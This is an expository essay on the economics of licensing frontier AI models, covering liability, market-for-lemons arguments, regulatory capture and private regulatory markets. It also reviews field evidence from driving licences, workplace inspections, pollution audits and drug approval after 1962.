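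A developer's assets don't affect whether the precautions are worthwhile, but they do affect whether a licence is needed to make the developer take them. With the original numbers, the precautions would pay for themselves only for a firm with more than $250 billion to lose, or $500 billion if victims had an even chance of winning in court. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is worth more than that on the stock market, unlike a start-up. The argument that developers couldn't pay for the harm they cause is therefore weaker for the largest technology companies, although much of their market value is expected future profit, which could disappear in a disaster.

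The loss from delay is also easy to exaggerate. A developer that has to wait loses all the sales it would have made, but if customers can use a rival's model in the meantime, society loses only the difference in quality between the two models. The loss to society is much larger if the agency holds up every developer at once, because customers then have no rival model to use.

Shavell (2005) examines two other ways a government can deal with firms that can't pay: a minimum level of assets and compulsory insurance. Both already exist in fields such as driving and hazardous waste. In the example, a minimum of $250 billion would make firms careful, but it would also shut out almost everyone. Compulsory insurance works well if the insurer can see how careful the firm is and adjust the premium. If it can't, insurance gives the firm even less reason to take care. Either way, no single insurer could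 pay a $1 trillion claim.

A tax on expected harm is more promising in theory. The developer would owe $10 billion if it released the model as it is and $2 billion if it took the precautions, so it would take them, and it would not have to wait for approval. But to set the tax, the government would have to know the probabilities of harm and whether the developer had taken the precautions.

In Shavell's model, it is often best to combine regulation, such as licensing, with lawsuits. The official standard can then be lower than it would need to be under regulation alone, because the prospect of being sued pushes the riskier firms to do more than the minimum. When firms can pay for only a tiny part of the harm, lawsuits add almost nothing to regulation. For AI, this supports limiting licences to catastrophic risks and leaving the courts to handle harms that developers can afford to pay for.

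### How a rule can enlarge a market

A safety rule can benefit customers as well as bystanders, and the industry may then sell more. The argument goes back to *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which showed how a market can collapse when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't.

Akerlof's example was used cars. Suppose the values owners place on their cars are spread evenly from nothing to $20,000, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Every car should change hands. But at a price of $10,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $5,000 to its owner and $7,500 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $10,000. If the price falls to $7,500, owners who value their cars at more than $7,500 stop selling, and the average car still on offer is worth only $5,625 to a buyer. The same happens at every price, so nobody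 sells a car.

Now suppose that an inspector bars any car worth less than $7,000 to its owner. The average car that passes is worth $13,500 to its owner and $20,250 to a buyer. If there are plenty of buyers, they will bid the price up to about $20,250, and at that price every owner of an approved car is willing to sell. The rule bans 35% of the cars, but the other 65% are now sold, whereas none were sold before.

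Leland found in 1979 that this kind of decline in quality is a general feature of markets where sellers know more than buyers. A minimum standard or licensing requirement makes people better off in a number of such markets, though it is not generally the ideal solution. Metzger, in a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, agreed that the problem is general but found that a minimum standard can do harm as well as good. Supporters of licensing therefore need to show more than that buyers can't judge quality.

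Certification may work better than licensing. An inspector could label the good cars without banning the rest, so someone who wanted a cheap car for spare parts could still buy one. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, Leland accepted that certification would probably be better than licensing even where licensing helps. Akerlof also listed private remedies, including guarantees and brand names. AI companies already have well-known brands, and customers can try a chatbot before paying for it.

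The lemons argument fits some AI products better than others. A hospital can't easily tell whether a diagnostic model will miss a rare cancer, so an official standard might persuade it to buy. But the main bills in Congress concern catastrophes, and most people who would die in an engineered pandemic would not be customers of the company whose model helped cause it. A customer who knew the exact risk might buy the model anyway. The case for licensing frontier models to prevent catastrophe therefore rests mainly on Shavell's argument about firms that can't pay, and supporters can't assume that such a licence would also increase sales.

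### How a rule can shrink a market

In the used-car example, an inspector who set the minimum at $18,000 instead of $7,000 would allow only a tenth of the cars onto the market. The owners of those cars would benefit, because buyers would pay up to $28,500 for each. Leland similarly warned that an industry that sets its own standard will probably set it too high.

Economists disagree about how common the benign cases are. In a theoretical study of licensing in skilled professions, Jonathan Berk of Stanford and Jules van Binsbergen found that licensing harms consumers, although Berk had initially assumed that it protects them (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2018). A standard removes charlatans, but it also reduces the supply of people who can do the work, so customers pay more for those who remain.

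George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million customers $5 a year and raises the profits of five companies by $80 million each. Customers lose $500 million and the companies gain $400 million, so the rule does more harm than good. But each company can easily afford lobbyists to support the rule, while no customer would hire one to save $5. Stigler thought the benefit most industries would want was control over the entry of new rivals, which a licence provides.

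Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) made the argument less absolute. Politicians need votes as well as industry support, and customers eventually notice high prices. In Peltzman's model, politicians therefore don't give the industry everything it wants, and prices end up between the competitive and monopoly levels. On this account, a licensing law can protect established firms and still do customers some good.

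Firms can also gain from a rule that raises their own costs if it raises their rivals' costs more. A $20 million licence application would be a minor expense for a company that spends billions on training, but it would take half the money of a start-up that has raised $40 million. *Rethinking Protection of Competition and Competitors* (Yandle, 2008) argues that industry supports many regulations for this reason. Yandle is best known for observing that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists on principle and the bootleggers because the bans were good for business. An AI licensing law could attract a similar alliance of safety campaigners and large developers. That would be a reason to read the bill carefully, but it would not show that the campaigners were wrong about the risk.

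Capture can also make a regulator too lenient. An agency might approve familiar applicants in two weeks after a superficial check and keep newcomers waiting for a year, which would harm both safety and competition. The theory is hard to test on AI because it can explain both why a developer would ask for licensing, as Altman did in 2023, and why a developer would lobby against it. Anyone who uses the theory to argue against licensing should also apply it to the alternatives, since companies lobby for weak liability laws too. We need data to know how often capture happens and how much harm it does.

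### The regulator's two errors

Even an honest agency makes mistakes. It can approve a harmful product, or it can delay or reject a useful one. If it asks for more evidence, it will make the first mistake less often but the second more often, and only better tests can reduce both.

Officials are blamed more for approving a harmful product than for delaying a good one. When an approved medicine kills people, their families appear on television and Congress holds hearings, but people who die waiting for a delayed medicine usually never learn that it could have saved them. Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, put this difference at the centre of *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of drug regulation at the FDA. In Carpenter's account, the agency's power depends on its reputation for protecting the public, and a bad approval does damage to that reputation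 that is hard to repair. President Kennedy gave a medal to Frances Kelsey, the reviewer who kept thalidomide off the American market, but reviewers are seldom honoured for approving a good drug early.

The bias could make delays much too long. In the worked example, the longest delay worth accepting is six months, but an agency that felt only a tenth of the cost of delay would accept sixty months.

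But concern for its reputation does not always make a regulator slow. Carpenter also found that organised patients can make delay damaging for the FDA, as AIDS activists did in the late 1980s. The people who lose from a delayed AI model include its developer, its investors and thousands of software companies, and they are much better at pressuring regulators than most patients. Officials who worry about competition with China may also press for speed. An AI agency might therefore tend to approve too much, at least until the first serious accident.

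Some caution about approval is also justified. An agency that delays a good model can still approve it later, but it can't recall a dangerous model that it approved once the developer has published it in full. The tests should therefore be stricter for models that a developer intends to publish in full than for those it can switch off.

Reputation can also produce results that look like capture. A reviewer who has seen twenty applications from one company knows how good its data usually are, and can approve the next one faster. A newcomer waits longer, even without any lobbying. Rules against lobbying would not fix this, but a published deadline for every decision might help.

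### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy the services of one. This is meant to keep the safety benefits of licensing while reducing the delay and the dependence on government expertise. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be one of the regulated companies.

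The government would set a target, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions at banks that use AI. Private regulators would compete to find the cheapest and most reliable way of meeting it. One might build software that continuously samples a bank's transactions, while another might use written rules and inspections. The government would audit the results and could withdraw the licence of a regulator that failed. A regulator could hold licences in several countries, so that a developer would not need a different one in each.

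Hadfield and Clark are trying to solve two problems: governments lack the skill to turn general aims into technical rules, and when they leave the job to industry bodies, private engineers end up making political decisions. The public can't read the International Organization for Standardization's AI standards for free, so Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for all fourteen that it had produced by the summer of 2022. A later standard from the same organisation calls for companies to adopt objectives such as fairness but lets them decide what those objectives mean.

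The proposal mainly improves one of Shavell's conditions, the regulator's knowledge. Private regulators could pay higher salaries than a government can, and they would lose customers if they were slow. The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills, which rely on independent verification organisations, have a similar structure.

Competition between licensed regulators is also the main danger, because a developer has a reason to prefer the more lenient one. Banks could similarly shop around for favourable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The problem is worse when there are few customers, as at the frontier of AI. A regulator with three clients would lose about a third of its income if one left for a more lenient rival. The government could assign regulators by lottery and pay them from a common fund, an approach that economists have tested on auditors. But regulators that don't have to win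 customers have less reason to be quick or inventive, and the market was meant to encourage both.

The proposal therefore relies on the government noticing when a private regulator is too lenient. The government can do this for bank fraud, because there are thousands of cases a year to count, but catastrophes are too rare. Suppose that each release has a 0.2% chance of causing a disaster under a careful regulator and a 1% chance under a careless one. After fifty releases, the careful regulator has a 90% chance of a spotless record, but the careless one still has a 61% chance. The government would have to judge the regulators' methods instead of their results, which requires the expertise it wanted them to supply. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets won't suit every case, and catastrophic risk looks like one of the harder ones.

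Registration would cost less than either system. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes that developers give the government a confidential account of each frontier model before deploying it, including its size, its training data, the tests they ran and the risks they know of. They would not have to pass a test to register. Commercial customers would have to check that a model was registered before using it, so the government could stop most business use by suspending the registration. Registration would then be something like a licence that every applicant receives automatically but can later lose.

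Holding back only the dangerous models could save a lot of money if there are few of them. If only one of ten releases carried the risk in the worked example, and a licence delayed each release by three months, licensing all ten would cost $20 billion in precautions and $30 billion in delay, to avoid $8 billion in expected harm. Holding back only the dangerous one would cost $5 billion. But the government would have to identify that model from the developer's own description, and the developer may not know which of its models is dangerous.

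## Field experiments on driving licences, inspections and audits

Researchers have used lotteries to study smaller parts of regulation, such as driving lessons, factory inspections and the choice of auditors, but nobody has used one to decide which industries need a licence.

### Licence holders who could not drive

A driving licence protects other road users only if bad drivers have trouble getting one. *Does Corruption Produce Unsafe Drivers?* (Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues, 2006) tested whether they did by following 822 people in Delhi who wanted a first licence to drive a car. Officially, an applicant had to pass a written test, wait at least 30 days on a learner's licence, and then pass a road test. The fees were 450 rupees (about $10).

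The researchers randomly assigned the applicants to three groups. They offered the bonus group 2,000 rupees, about a third of a month's pay for those with jobs, for getting the full licence within 31 days of the learner's licence. The lesson group could take up to 15 free half-hour driving lessons, and the comparison group got neither. Applicants who came back with a licence then faced a surprise driving test from an examiner who did not know their group. The test began with questions such as which pedal was the brake, and anyone who could not answer them failed without driving.

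In the comparison group, 61% of licence holders failed in this way. The figure was 69% in the bonus group and 11% in the lesson group. Yet the bonus group did best at the licensing office. Its members were 28 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to get a licence, and they got it 18 days sooner. Among people who tried to get one, the lesson group's advantage was only about 5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. (The version published in 2007, *Obtaining a Driver's License in India*, does report that both groups were more likely to get a licence.)

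Most successful applicants had hired an agent, a middleman who dealt with the licensing office for them. Only 12% of the agents' clients took the official road test, compared with 94% of the people who did not hire one. About a third of those who started without an agent and took the test had to retake it or hire an agent, and the proportion was nearly the same whether or not they had been offered lessons. Bertrand and colleagues infer that officials failed people arbitrarily to push them towards agents.

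Actors then visited 224 agents, posing as customers in different situations. Every agent told that the customer could not drive offered to get the licence anyway, for about the usual price. But only half would help a customer without proof of address, and only 8% could get the licence sooner than the 30-day minimum. A supervisor can check an address or a date in the file, but can't tell from it how well someone drove. An AI agency would have a similar problem if its licence conditions mostly required documents. It could easily confirm that a developer had filed a safety plan, but it would be much harder to tell whether the tests in the plan were any good.

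Microsoft has since tried out a smartphone system in the Indian city of Dehradun that scores the road test automatically. This leaves less to the examiner's judgement, which may help a little, but not if applicants can still pay to skip the test.

Only about half of the original 822 participants got a licence and returned for the final survey, so the failure rates compare those people rather than the full randomly assigned groups. The recruiters approached only men, and nobody recorded whether the bad drivers later crashed. Corruption on this scale would also be unusual in an American DMV. Still, the experiment shows that a licensing requirement can take applicants' time and money without keeping incompetent drivers off the road.

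### Training, and who counts as a driver

Even honest licensing might do little for safety if learning to pass a test does not make people drive more carefully. A trial in DeKalb County, Georgia, randomly assigned about 16,000 high-school students to a thorough driving course, a shorter course aimed at getting a licence, or no course at school. Stock, Weaver and colleagues (1983) reported in *Evaluation of safe performance secondary school driver education curriculum demonstration project* that students from both courses had fewer accidents and traffic violations, but only during their first six months of licensed driving.

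Peck (1996) reviewed the trial and later reanalyses for California's DMV in *Effectiveness of Novice Driver Education*, and was much more negative. Peck concluded that behind-the-wheel training had no safety benefit and increased teenage accidents because students got their licences earlier.

The two verdicts differ partly because they count different people. Accidents per licensed driver can fall while accidents per student rise, if the course puts more students on the road. *School-based driver education for the prevention of traffic crashes* (2001), a review of three trials, gives the DeKalb licensing rates as 87% with driver education and 84.3% without. The course would therefore have had to cut crashes per licensed driver by about 3% to leave the total number of crashes unchanged, and by more if students also started driving sooner. In a New Zealand trial in the same review, young men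 who took a course got their licences after 111 days instead of 300, and young women after 105 instead of 415.

Peck's way of counting is right for judging public safety, because the experiment randomly assigned students, some of whom became drivers only because of the course. The same question will come up with AI. If official approval persuades twice as many hospitals to use a diagnostic model, the model's total errors could rise even though each use is safer. The increase might be well worth accepting if the model is better than what the hospitals used before, but a regulator that tracked only errors per use would not notice it.

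### Graduated licences and the rise at 18

Graduated driver licensing lets teenagers drive first with supervision, then alone with limits on night driving and passengers, and finally without restrictions. NIH's *Graduated drivers licensing programs reduce fatal teen crashes* (2011) reports that every American state adopted some version between 1996 and 2011. States did not adopt their rules at random, so researchers have had to compare states and years with stronger and weaker rules, which is less reliable than a randomised experiment.

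The early results looked very good. NIH reported that the programmes cut fatal crash rates among 16- and 17-year-olds by 8 to 14%. *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers* found that fatal crash rates among 15- to 17-year-olds were 30% lower in states with laws rated "good" than in states with laws rated "poor". It used drivers aged 30 to 59 to account for other influences on crashes.

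Neither result covers 18-year-olds. A 2011 national study by Masten, Foss and Marshall did, and found that graduated licensing was associated with 26% fewer fatal crashes at age 16 but 12% more at age 18, according to UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Licensing programs reduce deaths among youngest drivers*. If 18-year-olds would have a little over twice as many fatal crashes as 16-year-olds without graduated licensing, the increase at 18 would cancel out the decrease at 16.

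There are at least two plausible explanations. Teenagers who drove less at 16 and 17 may reach 18 with less practice, or some may wait until 18 to get a licence to avoid the restrictions. Either way, part of the apparent benefit comes from delaying deaths rather than preventing them. Anyone evaluating staged licences, including those for medical AI, should therefore keep measuring harm after the last restriction ends.

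### Random inspections in California

The most direct test of whether safety enforcement harms firms comes from workplace inspections. Between 1996 and 2006, California's safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) matched 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Each pair came from the same industry and the same part of the state, and all the workplaces belonged to single-site firms with at least ten employees.

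Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the others (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (8.3% to 51.3%). The researchers used workers' compensation claims instead of the firms' own injury logs because inspectors often order firms to keep fuller logs, which makes an inspected firm look more dangerous than it was before. Levine (2012) told a House subcommittee that the decline lasted at least five years.

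The study found no significant change in jobs, payroll, sales, credit ratings or survival. But a study can miss a loss that is really there. The confidence intervals in Levine's testimony show how large such a loss could be:

| Outcome | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval | What the worst case would mean for a typical firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% | A sixth of one job, out of 34 |
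| Payroll | +0.5% | −2% to +3% | About $46,000 a year, out of $2.3 million |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% | $420,000 a year, if sales were $5 million |

The result for jobs is strong evidence against the claim that inspections destroy employment. The result for sales is much weaker, since many owners would consider an 8% loss a disaster. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms (about 18) and 5.6% of the others (about 23) had closed. There were so few closures that, by a rough calculation, inspections could still have raised the closure rate by 1.8 percentage points, or about a third.

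Levine also estimated that each inspection saved employers and their insurers $98,000 to $197,000 over five years. Only about $33,000 of this came from lower compensation costs. The rest depends on an insurer's survey in which executives guessed that each dollar of direct costs brought two to five dollars of indirect costs, such as lost production. The savings are probably real, but the larger figures are weak evidence of how big they are.

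Levine called the randomised design the "gold standard". The U.S. Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, a review of the study, rated its evidence only "moderate". Cal/OSHA had chosen the inspected firms at random, but the researchers did not have the list it chose from, so they had to find their own comparison firms, some of which might have been chosen for inspection and then skipped. The department accepted that the two groups had been on similar trends before the inspections, which makes a large bias unlikely.

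### A larger lottery, and the firms behind the average

The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) ran a lottery that avoids this problem. It listed the workplaces with the highest injury rates, and each local office entered the number it could inspect. Software then picked that many workplaces at random. Johnson and colleagues describe the procedure in an appendix to their study of the programme. They had the names of both the chosen and the unchosen workplaces.

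*A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, covers 13,251 workplaces on inspection lists between 2001 and 2010. Workplaces chosen for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries over about four years, and those actually inspected had an estimated 4% fewer. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this large about 7% of the time. The study found no significant effect on sales, employment or business survival.

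*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that each inspection reduced serious injuries by 9%, or 2.4 injuries over five years. Much of the difference probably comes from the comparison group. About a quarter of the workplaces that lost the first lottery got an inspection within the next three years anyway, which makes inspections look less useful unless the researchers adjust for it. The injury figures came from employers' own reports, a weakness the California study avoided.

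An average effect near zero on business can also combine gains at some firms with losses at others. Watson (2025), in *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement*, compared workplaces that OSHA fined after a surprise inspection with similar ones that it inspected but did not fine. After fines below $100 per worker, employment rose by about 5% and the chance of closure halved. After higher fines, employment fell by about 1% and the chance of closure rose by 70%. This increase is small in absolute terms, because only about 1% of unfined workplaces closed. Badly run workplaces may be more likely both to receive large fines and to close, although Watson matched workplaces on their earlier records to reduce this problem.

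Watson's explanation is that only some safety measures pay for themselves. A builder can largely protect workers from lead by washing contaminated clothing, but protecting them from methylene chloride, a solvent, requires expensive air filters and monitoring. The average OSHA fine was $12 per worker for lead violations and $6,500 for methylene chloride.

This limits how far the reassuring California result applies to AI. An employer pays for many workplace injuries through higher insurance premiums and lost working days, so an inspector who points out a loose railing may save the firm money. A developer would recover far less of what it spent on preventing an engineered pandemic, because most of the benefit would go to strangers. The precautions that matter most for frontier models are therefore more like the air filters than the laundry, and firms would be more likely to lose money on them.

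### Pollution in Gujarat

Pollution mostly harms outsiders too. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. A plant could buy a report for less than the cost of taking the samples, so some auditors probably made up their readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed this for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They assigned each plant an auditor by lottery and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a common fund, while other plants paid their auditors about 24,000. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers paid more to auditors whose readings were closest to those of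 the colleges.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant as meeting the standard. The new rules cut these false reports by 80%. The improvement did not come simply from hiring better people, because some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly when someone other than the plant had chosen and paid them. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

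The Gujarat remedy is cheap, and governments could easily apply it to the outside auditors that American AI companies have promised to hire. But Duflo and colleagues tested all the changes as a package, so they can't say whether the lottery would work without the repeat checks. Those checks depend on a second team getting an accurate result. Repeat samples from the same chimney should give similar numbers, but two teams testing an AI model may both miss the same dangerous ability.

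The audits also had a strong regulator behind them. Gujarat's pollution board could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and it kept the harshest penalties for the worst polluters, which probably explains why those plants cleaned up most. An honest audit of an AI model would achieve less if nobody could act on a bad result.

The experiment did not measure sales or profits, so it provides little evidence on whether better audits hurt the plants. The one clue is weak: the final survey reached 89% of the plants under the new rules and 84% of the others, and most of the missing plants had closed. Better audits evidently did not cause widespread closures, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

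Inspecting plants more often worked much less well than the audit reform. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment, run alongside the reform, that doubled the inspection rate for a random set of plants and required the extra visits to be random too. These plants improved their compliance only slightly. A 2014 working paper version of the study reports that officials cited them for violations more than twice as often but were no more likely to find extreme polluters, those emitting at least five times the legal limit.

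The regulator already had a fair idea of which plants polluted most. When it chose its own inspections, it visited half of the plants less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate that visits chosen by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would have. Johnson and colleagues similarly conclude that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing its targets better. An AI agency should therefore be wary of measuring safety by the number of models it has tested.

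In Gujarat, too, inspections that cost plants less brought less benefit. The 2014 working paper estimates that inspections in the treatment group cost plants about half as much, on average, as ordinary ones, because they were less likely to reach extreme polluters. A study may find that a rule did no harm to firms only because the rule had no effect. That does not explain the California finding, since injuries fell.

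### What a lottery can't show about innovation

All the inspection and audit experiments changed how officials enforced a law that both groups of firms already had to obey. They are good evidence on whether an extra inspection or an honest auditor does harm, but they do not measure the cost of the law itself. Levine acknowledged that the California study does not measure the cost of rules that firms follow without a visit, or the effect of knowing that an inspector might come. The experiments also do not measure the cost of waiting for approval, because an inspected factory can keep working. The Delhi experiment studied a licence, but it compared applicants with one another and had no group that could legally drive without one.

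The effects on innovation are harder to measure. The samples include only existing firms, so a founder who gave up on an idea after reading the rules would not appear in either group. None of the studies counted new products.

Slow losses are easy to miss even in firms that the researchers observe. Suppose a licensing rule cut a firm's annual sales growth by one percentage point. After five years the firm's sales would be about 5% lower than without the rule, well within the range of losses that the California study could not rule out. After thirty years they would be about a quarter lower.

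Firms also affect one another. If a lottery forced half the companies in an industry to wait for approval, the other half might take their customers, and the gap between the groups would exaggerate the loss to the industry. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* examines whether OSHA's inspections also change safety at workplaces it did not inspect. If they improve it, comparing inspected and uninspected firms understates the benefit.

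There are also too few frontier developers for a lottery among companies. Six developers can be split into three licensed and three unlicensed in only 20 ways, so even if every licensed company released fewer useful products than every unlicensed one, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. A government could more usefully assign auditors to AI companies at random, or pick some models at random for a second test by another team. That would show within a year or two whether the first testers were honest and competent. Researchers have to follow whole industries for decades, usually without a lottery, to learn what licensing does to innovation.

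## Drugs and medical devices: what approval rules did to innovation and safety

The longest record of how approval rules affect innovation is for drugs, because Congress made American drug law much stricter in 1962 and economists have counted new drugs ever since. Medical devices allow a more direct comparison because Europe and the United States have applied different rules to the same products.

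### How a new drug gets approved

A company first studies a candidate drug in the laboratory and usually in animals, to learn how it behaves in the body and at what dose it becomes poisonous. The company then sends the results to the FDA with a plan for testing the drug in people, and can start if the agency doesn't object within 30 days.

In Phase 1 trials, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, to look for harmful effects and find a tolerable dose. In Phase 2, they give it to up to a few hundred patients to look for signs that it works. Phase 3 trials involve hundreds or thousands of patients, usually assigned at random to receive either the new drug or a placebo or existing treatment. The company then submits all its evidence to the FDA, whose doctors, chemists and statisticians judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

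In 2021 the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry association, published the success rates of American drug development from 2011 to 2020:

| Stage | Average length | Share that succeed | Left from 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52% | 520 |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 29% | 150 |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 58% | 87 |
| FDA review | 1.3 years | 91% | 79 |

Fewer than 8% of the drugs that enter human trials reach the market, and those that do take 10.5 years on average to get there. The average review takes longer than the FDA's target of six to ten months because the agency first spends two months checking that the application is complete, and because some companies have to fix problems and reapply.

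Estimates of the cost of developing a drug differ widely. In 2016, DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen used confidential company data to estimate it at $2.6 billion per approved drug. In 2025, researchers at RAND estimated a median of $708 million for a sample of 38 drugs, but a few extremely expensive drugs raised the average to $1.3 billion. Both estimates include the cost of failed drugs and the return that investors could have earned elsewhere.

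These figures all include some testing that companies would do even if no law required it, so none of them measures the cost of regulation alone. Carpenter and Ezell point out that most of the cost of approval regulation comes from the required experiments rather than from the agency's decision. The review takes only about an eighth of the 10.5 years, so an instant decision would save a drug company little more than a year.

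The FDA keeps monitoring a drug after approving it. It inspects factories, collects reports of side effects, and can require further trials or a stronger warning on the label. Monitoring matters because trials miss rare harms. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has a 26% chance of including at least one case. Some harms also take time to appear. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a long trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes.

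### What happened with thalidomide

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects, especially missing or shortened limbs, in about 10,000 babies worldwide.

The American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States in September 1960. Under a 1938 law, a new drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly told the company that its safety evidence was inadequate and asked about reports of nerve damage in British patients. The application was still pending in November 1961, when the drug's German maker, Grünenthal, withdrew it in Germany because of birth defects. Richardson-Merrell gave up its application the following March.

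The FDA never approved thalidomide for morning sickness, but Richardson-Merrell had given the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors for trials, which the law barely regulated. The FDA eventually counted 17 affected American babies, some of whose mothers had obtained the drug abroad. In the 2025 debate that Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Tegmark put the number of American babies at over 100,000, which is nearly 6,000 times the FDA's count and ten times the usual estimate for the whole world.

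The thalidomide case is still a good argument for requiring approval of new drugs. West Germany, where no regulator had to approve them, had several thousand victims. But the law that protected Americans was already in force, and it required evidence of safety. The law Congress passed in response was mainly about evidence of effectiveness.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 on expensive new drugs that did not work. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, doubts that Kefauver's reforms would have passed without thalidomide. The 1962 law required companies to prove that a drug was effective for its stated purpose, as well as safe. It also removed the time limit on the FDA's decision and gave the agency control over human trials. Most of the American victims of thalidomide had been exposed in such trials, which the law's other provisions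 did not address.

### The fall in new drugs after 1962

From 1951 to 1962, companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs whose active molecule had not been sold before) a year in the United States. From 1963 to 1970, the average was 16.1.

Peltzman estimated how many new drugs would have reached the market without the law. Using data from 1948 to 1962, he related the number of new drugs to earlier growth in prescriptions and in spending on doctors. He then used that relationship to predict about 41 new drugs a year after 1962. The actual number was 25 a year lower, and he attributed the whole difference to the law.

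Peltzman also estimated the value of the 25 drugs lost each year, since losing them would not matter if they were useless. If companies had been tricking doctors into prescribing bad drugs, sales should have dropped within a few years as doctors found out. Sales of the drugs introduced before the law held up, so he concluded that most of them had been worth their price. He estimated that patients lost $300 million to $400 million a year because of the missing drugs, and another $50 million because old drugs faced less competition. He also estimated that they saved at most $100 million to $150 million a year on ineffective drugs, and probably less than half that. The net loss was similar to a tax of 5 to 10% on the $5 billion that Americans spent on drugs each year. Peltzman concluded that the law had harmed patients but not the drug companies.

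The number of new drugs had started to fall before the law, from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before it passed. Peltzman's model explains this earlier fall and predicts a recovery, but it uses only 15 yearly observations and leaves out the supply of scientific ideas. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, object that the model counts every change after 1962 that it can't otherwise explain as an effect of the law. Researchers might have used up the easy discoveries of the 1950s. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and drug companies, and the economist Stanley Lebergott told Congress that fewer risky drugs would have entered testing even if the FDA had done nothing.

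Grabowski and his co-authors compared the United States with Britain to separate these explanations. British companies had access to the same science, and Britain had many more thalidomide victims than the United States. Britain introduced safety reviews in 1963 but did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell to about a third of its earlier level in Britain and a sixth in the United States. If American research productivity would otherwise have fallen as much as Britain's, the American law cut it by a further half.

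In their more detailed estimates, Grabowski and colleagues found that the law made each new drug 1.8 to 2.3 times as expensive to develop. That increase was more than a third of the total rise in costs over the first decade. They chose their assumptions to avoid exaggerating the law's effect. For example, their comparison with Britain probably leaves out part of the effect, because British companies also wanted to sell in America and the law likely contributed to the British decline. The main weakness is that they had only two years of British data from before 1962. Even so, the evidence for a doubling of costs is much stronger than the evidence for Peltzman's claim that the law explains the entire fall in new drugs.

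Many of the missing drugs would have been bad ones. Peltzman sorted new drugs using evaluations the American Medical Association published in 1971. By his count, 20% of the evaluated drugs from 1960–62 were ineffective or no better than something cheaper, compared with 10% of those from 1964–70. But companies also introduced fewer effective drugs each year, with the average falling from 21 (64 in total) in the earlier period to 12 (85 in total) in the later one. That is a drop of over 40%, compared with 56% for all new drugs.

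These figures cover only new molecules, and the law may have done more good among other products. New combinations of old drugs, new brands and similar products fell from 298 a year to 94. Peltzman acknowledges that the Association was very critical of combinations, but he could not estimate how much money patients wasted on them. The National Academy of Sciences later reviewed the drugs introduced between 1938 and 1962, and the FDA judged about 1,050 of roughly 3,400 products ineffective. Peltzman therefore probably underestimated the waste the law prevented.

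Peltzman also assumed that doctors learn from experience whether a drug works. This is hard because many patients recover without treatment, so a doctor who sees twenty of them can't easily tell a slightly useful drug from a useless one. He had some evidence of learning, since drugs with poor evaluations lost about 13% of their market share a year. But a later study of heart stents found that hospitals learned almost nothing from using them. His estimate of a 5 to 10% tax is therefore much less certain than the fall in the number of drugs.

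### Faster review, paid for by drug companies

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay the FDA a fee when they apply for approval. The agency uses the money to hire reviewers and in return promises to meet deadlines. The fee for a full application was about $4.7 million in fiscal year 2026. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The law did not lower the standard of proof, so its effects show the harm from waiting separately from the burden of testing.

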